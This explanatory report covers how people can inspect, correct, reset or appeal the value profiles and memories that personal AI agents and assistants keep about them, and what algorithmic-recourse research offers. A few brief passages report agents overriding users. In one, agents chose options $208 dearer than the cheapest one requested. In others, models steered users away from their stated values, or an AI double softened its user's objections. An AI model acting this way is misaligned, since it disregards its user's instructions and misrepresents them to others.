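# How people can correct an AI agent that misrepresents their values

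## What does it mean for an AI agent to get someone's values wrong?

A personal agent is an AI system that acts for one person, its user, over time, using software tools and stored information about that person. The company or project that builds or runs the agent is its provider. Most personal agents run on a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and the tools let the model act outside the conversation, for example by searching shops, paying, sending email or filling in forms. Delegating to an agent carries more risk than asking a chatbot a question. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test for agents that bargain on someone's behalf, points out that a user who delegates a refund dispute or the sale of a bicycle gives the agent private information, a stake in the result and the power to commit them.

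To act well, an agent needs a value profile, which is whatever it stores or infers about its user's values, whether written as text or evident only in its actions. The agent misrepresents those values when its value profile, or an action based on it, differs from what the user would endorse as their own values (people can be wrong about those too, but that is a separate dispute). This can happen even when the agent completes its task. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026), which analyzed 73,093 Reddit posts by people who use the open-source agent OpenClaw, concluded that an agent can finish the job and still fail the person who delegated it. Users were particularly bothered by what the agent spent.

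### Where a value profile comes from

The plainest source is what the user states outright. OpenClaw keeps a text file about its user, and OpenClaw's *USER template* for that file has a line for the name, a line for the time zone, and then an open question, "What do they care about?", with the advice to build up the answer over time. Hermes Agent has a similar file for the user's role, preferences and communication style, as its developer explains in Nous Research's *Which File Does What?*

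Some agents start from an interview. In *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic's model Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees for less than ten minutes each, asking what they wanted to sell and buy, at what price, and in what bargaining style. The answers became each agent's standing instructions. The agents then traded with one another without going back to their users for approval, and in the run that counted they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (Fell, 2026) describes a slower process, in which Fell worked with 12 people in the UK on agents that would represent them on household energy questions. Each participant filled in a survey that included a standard values questionnaire, a model turned the answers into a written description, and the participant corrected it in an interview of about an hour.

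The third source is inference from chats and behaviour. Since April 2025, ChatGPT has had a background process that goes through past conversations and composes memory, which consists of notes about the user that the system reads later, as OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) tested how well a model can infer people's values from chats. Twenty people chatted casually with a bot, in most cases for several weeks, and a model then predicted each person's answers to a 57-item values questionnaire. The predictions agreed moderately with people's own answers, but ran too high on self-direction, the value of independent thought and action, and too low on tradition. When participants compared a chart of the predictions with a chart of their own answers, without knowing which was which, 15 of the 20 preferred the one built from their own answers.

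An agent that works from behaviour never observes a person's values directly. According to *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (Reusens, Goethals and Martens, 2026), shopping agents rely on proxies: prompts, earlier context, past behaviour and whatever demographic data they have. A purchase history records what someone chose from what was on offer, at prices they could afford that month.

### Values, preferences and beliefs

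Suppose that a woman has had an agent do her shopping through a year in which money was tight. She bought cheap things, asked about discounts and sent back anything that turned out dearer than expected. The agent has concluded that she puts low price first. In fact she cares most about how the workers who make her things are treated. The agent rates every product from 0 to 1 on price, delivery and labour standards, multiplies the ratings by weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and buys whatever has the highest total. With two shirts on offer, the sum might look like this:

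| | Price (weight 0.7) | Delivery (weight 0.2) | Labour standards (weight 0.1) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shirt A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.81 |
| Shirt B | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.58 |

Shirt A wins easily. Under these weights, going from the worst labour record to the best adds only 0.1 to a shirt's score, and a price difference of one seventh of the scale would cancel that. With weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, which are closer to what she would endorse, Shirt B would have won by 0.78 to 0.46.

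The agent has mistaken a preference for a value. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory underlies much of the research on values, defines them as desirable goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. In Schwartz (2023), *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, the ranking of values matters as much as their content, because almost any action serves some values at the expense of others, and the trade-off among them guides behaviour. A preference is narrower. It is what someone picks over something else, while a belief is what someone holds to be true. The shopper's choice of the cheaper shirt last March was a preference, and her conviction that she could not afford the other one was a belief, perhaps a correct one, but neither establishes what she considers important.

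Survey researchers faced the same problem long before shopping agents existed. A popular questionnaire sorted people into materialists and post-materialists partly by whether they chose "fighting rising prices" as a national goal. Schwartz cites work showing that this item classifies more people as materialists when inflation is high, and that replacing it with "creating more jobs" does the same when unemployment is high. The researchers thought they were measuring something deep-rooted, but the answers changed with the economy. An agent that learns someone's values from a year of receipts likewise infers lasting priorities from choices that may reflect that year's conditions.

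*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) notes that preferences also shift when people learn more about their options. The value underneath can stay the same. If the shopper found out tomorrow who sews Shirt A, she might never buy it again. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) go further in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* and argue that preferences cannot capture the full meaning of human values. Schwartz (2022) writes in *Understanding values* that people are seldom conscious of their values in everyday decisions and notice them mostly when two of them conflict. The shopper may never have told her agent about factory workers because nothing had prompted her to.

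### Where the error can sit

When the wrong shirt arrives, the buyer can't tell from the parcel what went wrong inside the agent. At least four things could have gone wrong, and a fix for one can be useless for another.

A mistake is easy to correct when the agent keeps its notes on the user's values in a written file. If the user opens the file and finds "puts low price first", she can replace the line with a better one. That is enough as long as the agent relies only on the file.

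Correcting an agent often takes more than editing a stored value. An inferred profile may have no line that anyone can edit, and the weight of 0.7 may exist only as a tendency in what the agent picks. ChatGPT shows users a summary of what it remembers, but OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that the summary can omit details, including some from sources the product doesn't display individually. The user therefore has to find out what the agent inferred before she can dispute it. Then she has to deal with the material behind the inference, because a process that goes through the same year of chats again could well reach the same conclusion. To remove a saved memory, OpenAI directs users to the memory itself, the chat where they first shared the information, and any file or connected app that contains it.

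Some errors come from the underlying model's defaults, which shape the agent's answers wherever the user's profile lacks information. Fell's interviews had not covered electric cars. When later asked about slowing down car charging when there is little renewable power, the agents talked about "core values" and benefits to the grid, while people worried about needing the car in a hurry. Whenever agent and person took opposite sides on that question, the agent was in favour and the person against. Fell attributes the similarity of the agents' answers to the models' training text and later tuning. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) describes a weakness of that tuning. Raters choose between pairs of answers, which doesn't capture their reasons or how strongly they hold their views, and developers then average the choices into a single standard. The user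 can't correct this kind of error by deleting a false note from her profile, and only the provider can change the default. She can add an instruction specific enough to outweigh it, as some of Fell's participants did, but the agent may then represent her correctly only on the question she tested.

Finally, an agent may have an accurate profile of someone's values but fail to act on it. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) found a gap between what models could recall about a user's preferences and how they used it, with health and emotional matters especially difficult. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives OpenAI's own 2026 scores of 82.8% for recalling facts and 71.3% for following preferences, up from 67.9% and 55.3% a year before. Failures are still common on both measures. The scores come from different tests, so the difference between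 them does not measure the gap between recall and action.

Abstract values make this step harder, because they seldom settle what to do. Tzeng and Dignum (2025), in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, give the example of a polluting factory that one person defends for the good of the community, because it brings jobs, and another opposes for the good of the same community. "Cares how workers are treated" is just as vague. It could mean wages, safety or the right to form a union, and a shirt can do well on one and badly on another. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) warns that context can also be lost when one agent passes a task to another. The shopper's agent might ask a sub-agent to "find a cheap shirt" without mentioning the workers. Editing the profile doesn't fix these errors, and editing it to prevent one bad purchase would make an accurate profile wrong. The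 user needs a rule about when an item in the profile applies, a question from the agent before it pays, or a better model.

### Kinds of error

Errors also differ in kind. Some items are false. *Cognitive Digital Twins* (Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that correctly predicts a person will miss appointments but attributes this to low motivation, when the cause is unreliable transport. The correct predictions make the label seem better founded than it is. The same is true of the shopping agent's label, "puts low price first", which predicted a year of purchases quite well.

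An item can also be outdated. OpenAI gives the example of a traveller who asked for dinner tips in Singapore and still gets recommendations for restaurants there long after returning home. Values also change, though more slowly than a person's location. If the shopper really did put price first until last spring, the agent's earlier purchases were right when it made them, and only the later ones need correcting.

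An agent can also misrepresent someone by applying a true preference outside its scope. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *BenchPreS*, tested whether models hold back a user's stored preferences when writing to third parties, where social or institutional norms may make them inappropriate. The models that followed preferences most faithfully also over-applied them most. In an example from *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026), a user asks for a gift for a cat, and stored words such as "reunion" and "lively" pull the answer towards a party. *PairPref* (2026) tested models on 1,227 pairs of situations where a still-valid preference may or may not be relevant. Models often selected the appropriate reply from a list but applied the preference in both situations when writing their own. A correction can produce the same error. One of Fell's participants opposed a social tariff,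 a cheaper energy rate for struggling households, and had the agent's description changed to match. The agent then objected to a later proposal involving such a tariff, but the participant was neutral about it.

Many corrections in Fell's study were about how strongly a value or trait applied to the participant. "I'm *moderately* open to new experience", one participant insisted; another, described as environmentally responsible, wasn't sure the description was deserved. The agents never chose "neither", which people sometimes did, and they chose "strongly" much more often. In the study by Yun and colleagues, participants most readily accepted a model's imitation of them when it matched both what they would have said and how strongly they would have said it.

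Missing information can also do harm. One of Fell's participants, who had a health condition, saw the danger that an agent unaware of it might suggest turning the heating down. Omissions are hard to find because a user reading the profile sees only what is there.

A single profile can contain several of these errors. In the shopping agent's weights, the claim about price is false, and the concern for workers is correctly included but far too weak at 0.1. The weights add up to one, so she cannot raise the weight for workers without lowering another.

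### Acting for a person and standing in as that person

Whether something counts as an error depends on the agent's job. Fell distinguishes an agent that acts for a user from a model that stands in for the person. The agent succeeds if the user feels well served, and the model succeeds if it matches what the person would actually say or do. A personal preference agent does both jobs at once, and it can succeed at one and fail at the other. In Anthropic's market, for example, one agent bought its user the same snowboard he already owned, which matched his taste almost perfectly but was nearly useless to him.

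When an agent stands in for a user, other people take its words for the user's own, a problem that mostly doesn't arise when an agent shops. Bonagiri and colleagues imagine a designer, Maya, whose AI double commits her to deadlines she would have questioned and softens objections she would have made outright. Her colleagues may not know who wrote the messages, and they will judge her by them. Designers disagree about how far an agent should stand in for someone. *From Role to Person* (2026) proposes workplace agents modelled on a particular colleague but holds that they should never impersonate that colleague or commit to anything on their behalf. *Habermolt* (2026) lets an agent speak for an absent person in a group deliberation, provided the person writes the original input and can afterwards inspect and correct what the agent said.

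If the shopper's agent buys Shirt A, she has a shirt she did not want. If it also posts a review in her name praising the low price, other people now hold a false belief about her, and changing the weights will not correct that belief.

### Know, correct, undo, appeal

The shopper may need to know that the agent ranks price first and that this is why Shirt A keeps arriving. She may also need to correct the ranking by contesting the agent's record of her. This differs from recourse in the machine-learning sense, where she would change her own situation to get a different result. Bonagiri and colleagues propose rights that would meet many of these needs: to know that a system is modelling you, to inspect its main claims, to contest its inferences, to limit where they apply and to retire the model.

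Correcting the profile does not return the shirts the agent already bought. Undoing past actions is a separate task that involves other parties, such as a shop whose return window has closed or the people who read that review. The correction itself can also fail, because the provider may refuse it, or accept it while the agent keeps buying as before. The user then needs an appeal, in which someone other than the original decision-maker reconsiders the decision, so asking the same agent again does not count.

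## How can people correct today's personal agents?

The shopper whose agent puts low price first would probably start in a settings menu. As of late 2026, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot all keep notes about their users and let them read and delete at least some of them. These assistants increasingly use the notes to take actions as well as to answer questions. According to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, Claude's chat has shared one memory with Claude Cowork, an agent for office tasks, since August 2026. A wrong note from a chat about shirts can therefore affect a task that Cowork does weeks later.

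### What users can see

ChatGPT gives an incomplete summary of what it remembers. It also lists sources under some answers, such as a past chat, a saved memory or a connected email. The shopper could use this list to trace a bad suggestion to the conversation behind it, and she can mark a source as not relevant. But OpenAI warns that the list may not show every factor that shaped the answer.

Claude sorts its notes into short topic files. Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* says the list of these files contains everything Claude remembers about the user. But Claude can also search old chats, and that feature has its own switch, so a conversation may still affect an answer after the user has deleted the topic file that came from it. By default, Claude doesn't save religious beliefs, politics or other sensitive subjects, which protects privacy but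 leaves out some of the values people hold most firmly. Someone whose faith governs what she buys would have to turn on the setting that saves these subjects and then explain her beliefs again, because Claude doesn't add them from earlier chats.

Gemini users got a comparable view only in November 2026. Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary*, reported that they can now see, edit and delete what Gemini remembers. Google says the feature is limited to adults in the United States with a paid plan, but Keverenge found it working in a browser on a free account outside the country. Ellis (2026), in *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you*, welcomed the change because users had struggled to keep track of what Gemini remembered. In July, Google was still telling people in its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* to delete a whole chat if they wanted Gemini to stop using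 something from it.

Copilot keeps a list of saved memories in its personalization settings, where users can delete one entry or all of them. Microsoft says the workplace version also merges related memories and updates outdated ones automatically. That keeps the list short, but merging could change the wording of a correction that a user had phrased carefully.

The open-source agents OpenClaw and Hermes Agent are the most transparent. Their notes on the user are plain text files, which she can open in any editor, change line by line, copy or delete. She still can't see how much weight the model gives a line, or what it assumes when the file has no relevant line.

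A copy of the profile is useful if the user later needs to show what it contained. Anthropic includes all of Claude's memory in its data exports, and Google lets users download their Gemini data. In workplace accounts, Anthropic doesn't log changes members make to their own memories, so an old export may be the only record of an earlier version.

### What goes into the notes

Users write very few of these notes themselves. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,050 ChatGPT memory entries from 80 regular users, mostly in Europe and the United States, who requested their own chat records under EU data-protection law and donated them. Only 84 entries (4%) came from user messages containing a request such as "remember" or "note that". ChatGPT created the other 96% unprompted. The researchers searched for set phrases and may have missed requests worded differently,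 but hardly enough to change the overall result. When Microsoft launched Copilot's memory, it said that Copilot would save information only when the user clearly intended it to. By February 2026, Microsoft was describing a system that saves key information automatically.

Dash and colleagues used a language model to label the entries, checked a sample of the labels by hand, and found psychological information in 52% of the entries. Nearly three quarters of those entries recorded desires, a category that covers preferences, wishes and goals. Only 11% of them, or about 6% of all entries, recorded beliefs, the category that includes values, although some of the goals may reflect values too. About a third of the participants had health information in memory, even though OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT not to save sensitive information unless the user asks.

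The entries stayed fairly close to what people had typed. On average, 84% of the words in an entry also appeared in the user's history, which included earlier memories. The figure fell to 47% when the researchers compared each entry only with the message that had triggered it. They also had a language model judge whether the entries followed from the history. It rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. Some entries received low ratings because the model didn't have access to files that users had uploaded.

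An entry can pass these tests and still misdescribe the user's values. Dash and colleagues compared entries with chats but did not ask the 80 participants whether the entries were right about them. When one participant typed "Give me bands like Nirvana", ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana." That is a reasonable guess, but the person might have been choosing music for someone else's party. Even an entry in the user's own words can mislead. If the shopper asked for "the cheapest white shirt" every month of her bad year, a memory that she looks for the cheapest shirt would be grounded in her chats but no better a guide to her values than her receipts. If earlier memories count as part of the history, a mistaken entry can also lend support to a later one that repeats it.

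The study covers ChatGPT's older list of saved memories, where each entry is a sentence that a user can check. OpenAI now also offers a broader summary that it updates continually, so text that a user has corrected may later change.

### Correcting the profile

The simplest correction is to tell the agent that it is wrong, and all four commercial assistants accept this. Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* gives the example of a traveller who reminds Gemini about preferring window seats. This works for false, outdated or missing items if the user already knows about them, and it lets her say how strongly she holds a value. However, only the agent's note of her remark lasts. "I don't care what this one costs" could become a note about one shirt, about clothes or about money in general, so she should read the saved note.

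If she edits the note herself, she controls the wording. In ChatGPT she can highlight a passage in the summary and type a correction. In Claude she can rewrite the topic file, and Anthropic says that the change then applies to every later conversation, though experiments would need to test whether models really behave differently after an edit. Editing suits errors that she can point to in the text, including a value described too strongly or too weakly, but she can't edit an inference that the product never displays.

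Deleting a note can take more than one step because the same information is often stored elsewhere. Claude keeps a memory after the user deletes the chat it came from. Anthropic's previous system dropped deleted conversations from its summary, so a long-standing user could easily assume that deleting the chat is still enough and leave the note in place. For something that Gemini had learned from a connected app such as Gmail, Google told users in the spring of 2026 to delete every chat containing it and also disconnect the app. If they did only one of these, Gemini could still find the information in the other place. ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" option reduces references to a piece of information without deleting its source. This may spare someone a painful reminder, but it is a poor way to correct a misrepresented value, since the user might stop noticing an error that still affects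 the answers she gets.

Standing instructions, called custom instructions in ChatGPT, tell the agent what to do, whereas most notes describe the user. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* explains that the user types and submits what she wants Gemini to remember, and Gemini keeps the text until she deletes it. An instruction is the best way to limit where a preference applies. "Before buying clothes, check how the maker treats its workers, and ask me if you can't find out" would deal with the shirts without making the agent investigate every purchase of printer paper. An instruction can also fill a gap in the profile or counter a default of the underlying model.

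However, models don't always accept a user's unusual priorities. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on how well they support people's control over their own lives. In one set of tests, an invented user had to choose between an odd value, such as one involving palindromes, and a conventional benefit, such as money. The researchers scored whether the model accepted the value or steered the user towards the benefit. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst on these tests. The models answered questions rather than carrying out tasks, and companies have since replaced many of them, but a user with unconventional values still has reason to check that her instruction works.

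### Stopping or undoing an action

A user can also intervene when the agent is about to act. She can refuse Shirt A without knowing whether the agent relied on a false note or a hidden inference, or ignored an accurate profile. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examined 22 agent systems and found several ways for users to intervene. In some systems, users write rules about when the agent must ask for approval. In others, they can interrupt the agent or take over the task. ChatGPT's agent had a "watch mode", which required the user to supervise it on sensitive sites such as those of banks. Gemini Spark, Google's agent that works in a remote browser, has buttons for stopping it and for taking control.

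Refusing one purchase doesn't change the profile. The agent may propose Shirt A again next month, or wrongly conclude that she dislikes the colour. Feng and colleagues also point out that an agent might nudge people towards approving, and that people whose job is to watch it may stop paying attention. Google nevertheless relies heavily on users watching the agent. It warns that Gemini can make purchases or share data unexpectedly, and it tells people who let Gemini operate apps on their phones that they are responsible for what it does on their behalf.

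A user has fewer options once the agent has acted. A Gemini user who dislikes an answer can select "Try without personalization" to get one that doesn't draw on her profile. This is a rough test of whether the profile caused the problem, since two answers to the same question can also differ by chance. She can also look up her orders in Gemini, but she has to arrange with the shop to return a shirt. Some ChatGPT users have a version history for saved memories, but it doesn't cover anything the agent bought because of those memories.

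### Starting over

A reset can remove an inference that the user has no way of finding, but it also removes everything the agent had right. Resetting Claude's memory permanently deletes all memories, including those for separate projects, while pausing it keeps existing memories. In ChatGPT, "Delete and turn off memory" deletes the information shown in the summary but not past chats. If the shopper turns memory on again later, ChatGPT may create new memories from those chats, so she would have to delete them too to start afresh.

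Users often want to keep the memory but stop it from influencing one kind of task. Gemini lets them turn off personalization for a single chat. But TechRepublic's *Claude Memory Now Follows You Into Cowork* (2026) points out that Claude users cannot keep memory active in chat while blocking it in Cowork. A partial workaround is to run Cowork on the user's own computer, where it doesn't use memory.

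### Complaining to the provider

Personal settings don't change a model's defaults, and they may not work as described. In either case, the user has to go to the provider. With Google, she can fill in a help centre form or choose "Report legal issue" under an answer from Gemini. She can use either to object to the processing of her personal data or to ask Google to correct inaccurate personal data in Gemini's answers. Google presents these as rights under certain privacy laws, so whether she has them depends on where she lives. It is also uncertain whether a statement that she "puts low price first" counts as inaccurate when a year of receipts supports it.

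Anyone can send ordinary feedback, and it is the channel most likely to alert the provider to a faulty default. Google's trained reviewers use it to find problems and improve the service, not to decide individual cases. But sending feedback also gives Google up to 24 hours of the user's chats, even if she has told it not to save her activity, and Google may keep what its staff review for up to three years.

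None of these products offers review by someone independent of the provider. If Google rejects a correction, or accepts it but Gemini's behavior doesn't change, the user can ask Google again or go to a regulator or a court. Users of OpenClaw and Hermes Agent can change a line in the file without anyone's permission, but if the change has no effect, they can only report a bug to the developers.

### Requiring the controls by law

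Companies introduced most of these controls voluntarily and could withdraw them. Feng and colleagues propose that regulators require such controls. Governments already regulate interfaces in other fields. For example, marketing emails in the United States, Canada, Britain and the EU must have a one-click unsubscribe button. A company that has to provide a button also has to build what the button does, so a rule about the interface can change the system behind it.

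The researchers used their 22 systems to identify six design patterns that a law could require. One is to let users inspect, change, delete and add to a system's memory, because it may contain wrong inferences about them. The researchers warn that developers could discourage people from using these controls by hiding them deep in a settings menu, and suggest regulating how many clicks it takes to reach them.

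The current products do fairly well by that measure. ChatGPT's memory page is three steps away (Settings, Personalization, Memory) and Claude's is two. But the number of clicks measures only how quickly a user reaches the control. Someone who wants ChatGPT to forget a single fact may find the right page in seconds and then take hours to find the other copies. A right to edit memory also wouldn't fix errors outside the notes. The proposal would partly address controls that don't work by having independent evaluators check that each one behaves as expected.

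Feng and colleagues would begin by regulating the patterns that companies have least commercial reason to adopt. Editable memory is probably not one of these, because it makes a product more pleasant to use. They would still regulate it, because a developer might otherwise remove it for convenience, under competitive pressure, or after an experiment in which users who could not edit the memory spent more time with the product.

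### Channels by product

A dash in the table means the provider's memory and privacy pages do not describe the channel, though the product may have it elsewhere.

| Channel | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini | Copilot | OpenClaw, Hermes Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling the agent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Editing a stored note | Summary or saved memories | Topic files | Memory summary, officially for US adults on a paid plan | Saved memories | Text file |
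| Standing instructions | Custom instructions | Custom instructions in the older memory system | Instructions for Gemini | Saved as memories | Text file |
| Approving or stopping an action | Watch mode (as of 2025) | — | Task permissions, stop, take control | — | — |
| Rejecting or undoing afterwards | Mark a source as not relevant | — | Regenerate without personalization | — | Restore an old copy of the file |
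| Resetting | Deletes the summary, keeps chats | Deletes all memories | Delete all chats and disconnect apps | Delete all memories | Delete the file |
| Complaining | Support or privacy request | Support or privacy request | Feedback, form or legal report | Support or privacy request | Bug report |
| Independent review | None | None | None | None | None |

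## What can research on algorithmic recourse contribute?

A user who can edit her value profile still has to work out what to change, and by how much. Machine-learning researchers have studied a related problem, called algorithmic recourse, since about 2018. They look for changes that people, mostly rejected loan applicants, could make to their own situation to change a model's decision. Their methods are good at measuring how hard a decision is to change, but the researchers generally assume that the model is right about the person, which a misrepresented user disputes. More recent work on contestation doesn't make that assumption and suits her case better, but it needs some adapting because the researchers had loans and exams in mind.

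### Actionable recourse

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2019), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, gave the problem its standard form. A model *f* takes a list of facts about a person, *x*, such as income, debt and number of credit cards, and returns +1 to approve a loan or −1 to reject it. For someone it rejects, the researchers look for an action *a*, a set of changes to those facts, that solves this problem:

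minimise cost(*a*; *x*) subject to *f*(*x* + *a*) = +1 and *a* ∈ *A*(*x*)

Here *A*(*x*) is the set of changes that person could really make. The goal is to find the easiest one that would get her the loan.

Debt is an actionable feature, because an applicant can pay some of it off. Age is immutable. A PhD is conditionally immutable, because people can earn one but can't later lose it. The researchers' software either finds the easiest action that would get the applicant approved or proves that none exists. It can also produce a list of alternative actions, called a flipset. In their invented example, an applicant could cut her credit cards from five to three, pay her debt down from $3,250 to $1,000, or open both a savings account and a retirement account. The method works on linear models, which multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results, as the shopping agent does with its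 ratings.

Ustun and colleagues use percentiles to measure how much a person must change to get approved, which lets them compare features as different as credit cards and dollars of debt. If the required change is 0.25, every way of getting approved involves moving at least one feature by at least 25 percentiles. A recourse audit repeats this calculation for everyone the model rejects. The researchers audited models trained on the records of 30,000 credit-card holders. Making the models rely on fewer features hardly affected accuracy, but it raised the median required change from 0.20 to 0.39 and left some people with no recourse. The obstacle was a feature recording whether someone had ever defaulted, which a developer could replace with one for recent defaults. In another test, the researchers trained one model on people of all ages and another on the same data without anyone under 35.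 The median required change for young adults was 0.14 under the first model and 0.66 under the second.

Measuring difficulty in percentiles implies that a given change is equally hard for everyone, which it isn't. *Algorithmic Recourse* (2020) left open whether difficulty should be measured for the individual or the population. In *Low-Cost Algorithmic Recourse for Users With Uncertain Cost Functions* (2021), annotators stood in for 100 synthetic users with stated preferences. They preferred the recommendations of a method designed for uncertainty about how hard each change is for the user in 57% of cases, and those of the strongest competing method in 25%. *Cost-Adaptive Recourse Recommendation by Adaptive Preference Elicitation* (2024) proposes asking the person a series of questions before recommending anything. This is sensible, but it means that calculating the "easiest" change requires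 knowing what the person minds giving up. An agent that misrepresents its user would probably get that wrong too; the shopping agent, for example, would treat paying more as the worst thing it could ask of her.

### When recourse stops working

*The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse* (Venkatasubramanian and Alfano, 2020) explains why people need recourse. Someone may need a loan to buy a car, the car to reach a well-paid job, and the job to support a family, so a single rejection can upset the whole plan. Recourse is also valuable to people who never use it. Like friendship, it assures them of help if they ever need it, which lets them plan ahead and trust the system. Likewise, the shopper can delegate more of her shopping if she knows that she could correct a mistake.

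That trust depends on the recommendation still working once she has followed it. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema et al., 2025) cites earlier findings that recommendations can fail after developers update a model, even if they only retrain it on the same data. Recommendations can also fail because people follow them. Suppose a company screens job applicants with a model that has learned that good programmers tend to have a master's degree or a lot of activity on GitHub, a site for sharing code. If the company advises rejected applicants to be more active there, many may use tools that post something automatically every day. Activity then stops being a sign of skill, the retrained model gives it no weight, and the people who followed the advice are rejected again. A master's degree still predicts skill, because studying for it makes people better programmers.

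König and colleagues distinguish between gaming, which changes the prediction but not the outcome being predicted, and improvement, which changes both. An ordinary counterfactual explanation gives the set of facts closest to the applicant's own that the model would accept. Causal recourse also considers how changing one fact affects the others, but it still aims only to change the model's decision. In the researchers' tests, both often failed after the model was retrained. Improvement-focused recourse, which recommends only actions that make the applicant better qualified, held up across a wide range of conditions. Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion with credit data in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*. Models that took causes into account gave people less reason to game them, for example by opening dummy credit-card accounts.

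Personal agents change often, so users may worry that an update will undo their corrections. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano suggest that a recommendation should either stay valid indefinitely or carry an expiry date, and that anyone who follows it in time should get the promised result even if the rules have changed. A provider could similarly promise that a user's corrections will carry over to the next model.

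### Changing the person or changing the profile

Under ordinary recourse, the shopper would buy more expensive, ethically made clothes until the agent inferred something else about her. That might work, but she would have to pay more for clothes, which she couldn't afford in a year when money was tight. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano warn against recommending very burdensome changes, because people may blame themselves for failing to make them. By the definitions of König and colleagues, she would also be gaming the agent, since her purchases would change while her values stayed the same. An improvement-focused method couldn't help her, because nothing about her needs improving.

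The agent could also easily draw the wrong conclusion. Buying expensive shirts could reflect concern for workers, but it could also reflect a taste for luxury or a pay rise. In *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026), personal agents inferred a user's wealth from as little as one email. When users asked for the cheapest option, the agents gave them one that cost $208 more than the cheapest, because they reasoned that the users could afford it. If the shopper spent more to show her principles, she might only teach the agent to spend her money more freely.

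Venkatasubramanian and Alfano recognised that recourse covers only part of the problem. Someone who gets an unfavourable decision based on correct data has to change something to get a better one, but if the data is faulty or incomplete, somebody has to correct it. They call this correction "appeal", although it doesn't require a second decision-maker. They recommend covering both situations in one notice, since the person writing it often can't tell which applies. The notice would list changes that would lead to approval, an office to contact if the recipient already meets those conditions, and a deadline for making the changes otherwise. A shopping agent could do this in two sentences, by telling a user that it chose a shirt because low price is her top priority and showing her where to correct that.

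In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) distinguish recourse, which aims to change a future decision, from contestation, which aims to change a past one. They also point out that developers and decision-makers have to show that a model is reliable overall, but the person affected has to detect the error in her own case. They define contestability as having enough information to demand that a decision be revoked, and they doubt that counterfactual explanations usually provide that information.

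### When is a decision wrong?

In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) formalize contestation, as earlier work had formalized recourse. They start with a variable, *y*, that the decision-maker wants to know but can't observe. For a bank, *y* might be whether an applicant will repay a loan, with *y* = 1 if she will. A decision is normatively correct if it matches *y*. "Normatively" refers to the bank's own principle of lending to people who repay, whether or not that principle is a good one.

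A bank can't know in advance whether an applicant will repay, so it relies on probabilities. Let *p*(*x*) be the true probability that someone with features *x* will repay, and let τ be the threshold above which the bank lends. The epistemically correct decision is to approve exactly when *p*(*x*) is greater than τ. The bank's actual decision can differ because it uses a model's estimate in place of *p* and its records in place of the true *x*. If τ is 0.8, rejecting someone whose true probability is 0.75 is epistemically correct, but it is normatively incorrect if she would have repaid.

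To apply this to a value profile, the best replacement for *y* is whether she would endorse a statement as describing her own values. So *y* = 1 if she would endorse "low price comes first for me", and the agent decides whether to put that statement in her profile. A bank that grants a loan eventually finds out whether it is repaid, but no later event reveals what someone values. Her future purchases can't serve as *y*, because the agent misread her values from her purchases in the first place, and if the agent does the buying, they partly reflect its own mistakes. What she tells the agent today is evidence about *y*. It is much better evidence than a loan applicant's promise to repay, but people can misjudge how they rank their values.

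If 80 of 100 shoppers with receipts like hers would endorse the statement, an agent that records it whenever the probability of endorsement is above 0.7 will record it for all 100. Given the receipts, all 100 entries are epistemically correct, but 20 of them misrepresent the user. The shopper could therefore accept that the agent reasoned well and still be right that her entry is wrong.

### Errors somewhere nearby

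Many researchers have hoped that standard explanation methods would give people grounds for contesting decisions, because someone could notice when an explanation conflicts with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues found such a conflict in a German credit dataset. A model turned down an applicant who had asked for 1,344, but it would have approved the same person for 1,382, even though asking for more money should hardly make someone a safer borrower.

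The researchers prove that a conflict like this can show that the model made a mistake without showing that the rejected applicant should have been approved. Suppose that the bank lends to people with more than a 50% chance of repaying. One applicant's true chance is 20%, but the model estimates 40% and rejects her. A very similar applicant has a true chance of 26%, but the model estimates 52% and approves the loan. Similar people should get similar decisions, so the model has made a mistake. But both true chances are below 50%, so the mistake was approving the second applicant, and rejecting the first was correct.

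Two other popular methods have the same weakness. LIME fits a simple linear model to the original model's outputs for cases close to the person's own, which shows whether each feature pushes the result up or down. If the direction contradicts common sense, this shows at most that the model's probability is off for some nearby case, and the model may still have made the right decision in all of them. Anchors looks for a short rule that almost guarantees the model's decision in similar cases. If the rule conflicts with a sound reason for deciding the other way, the model must be wrong about someone with a similar case, but not necessarily about the person complaining. All of this also assumes that her common sense is right, and it may not be. For example, lenders have good reason to treat applicants aged 17 and 18 differently, even if they are otherwise similar.

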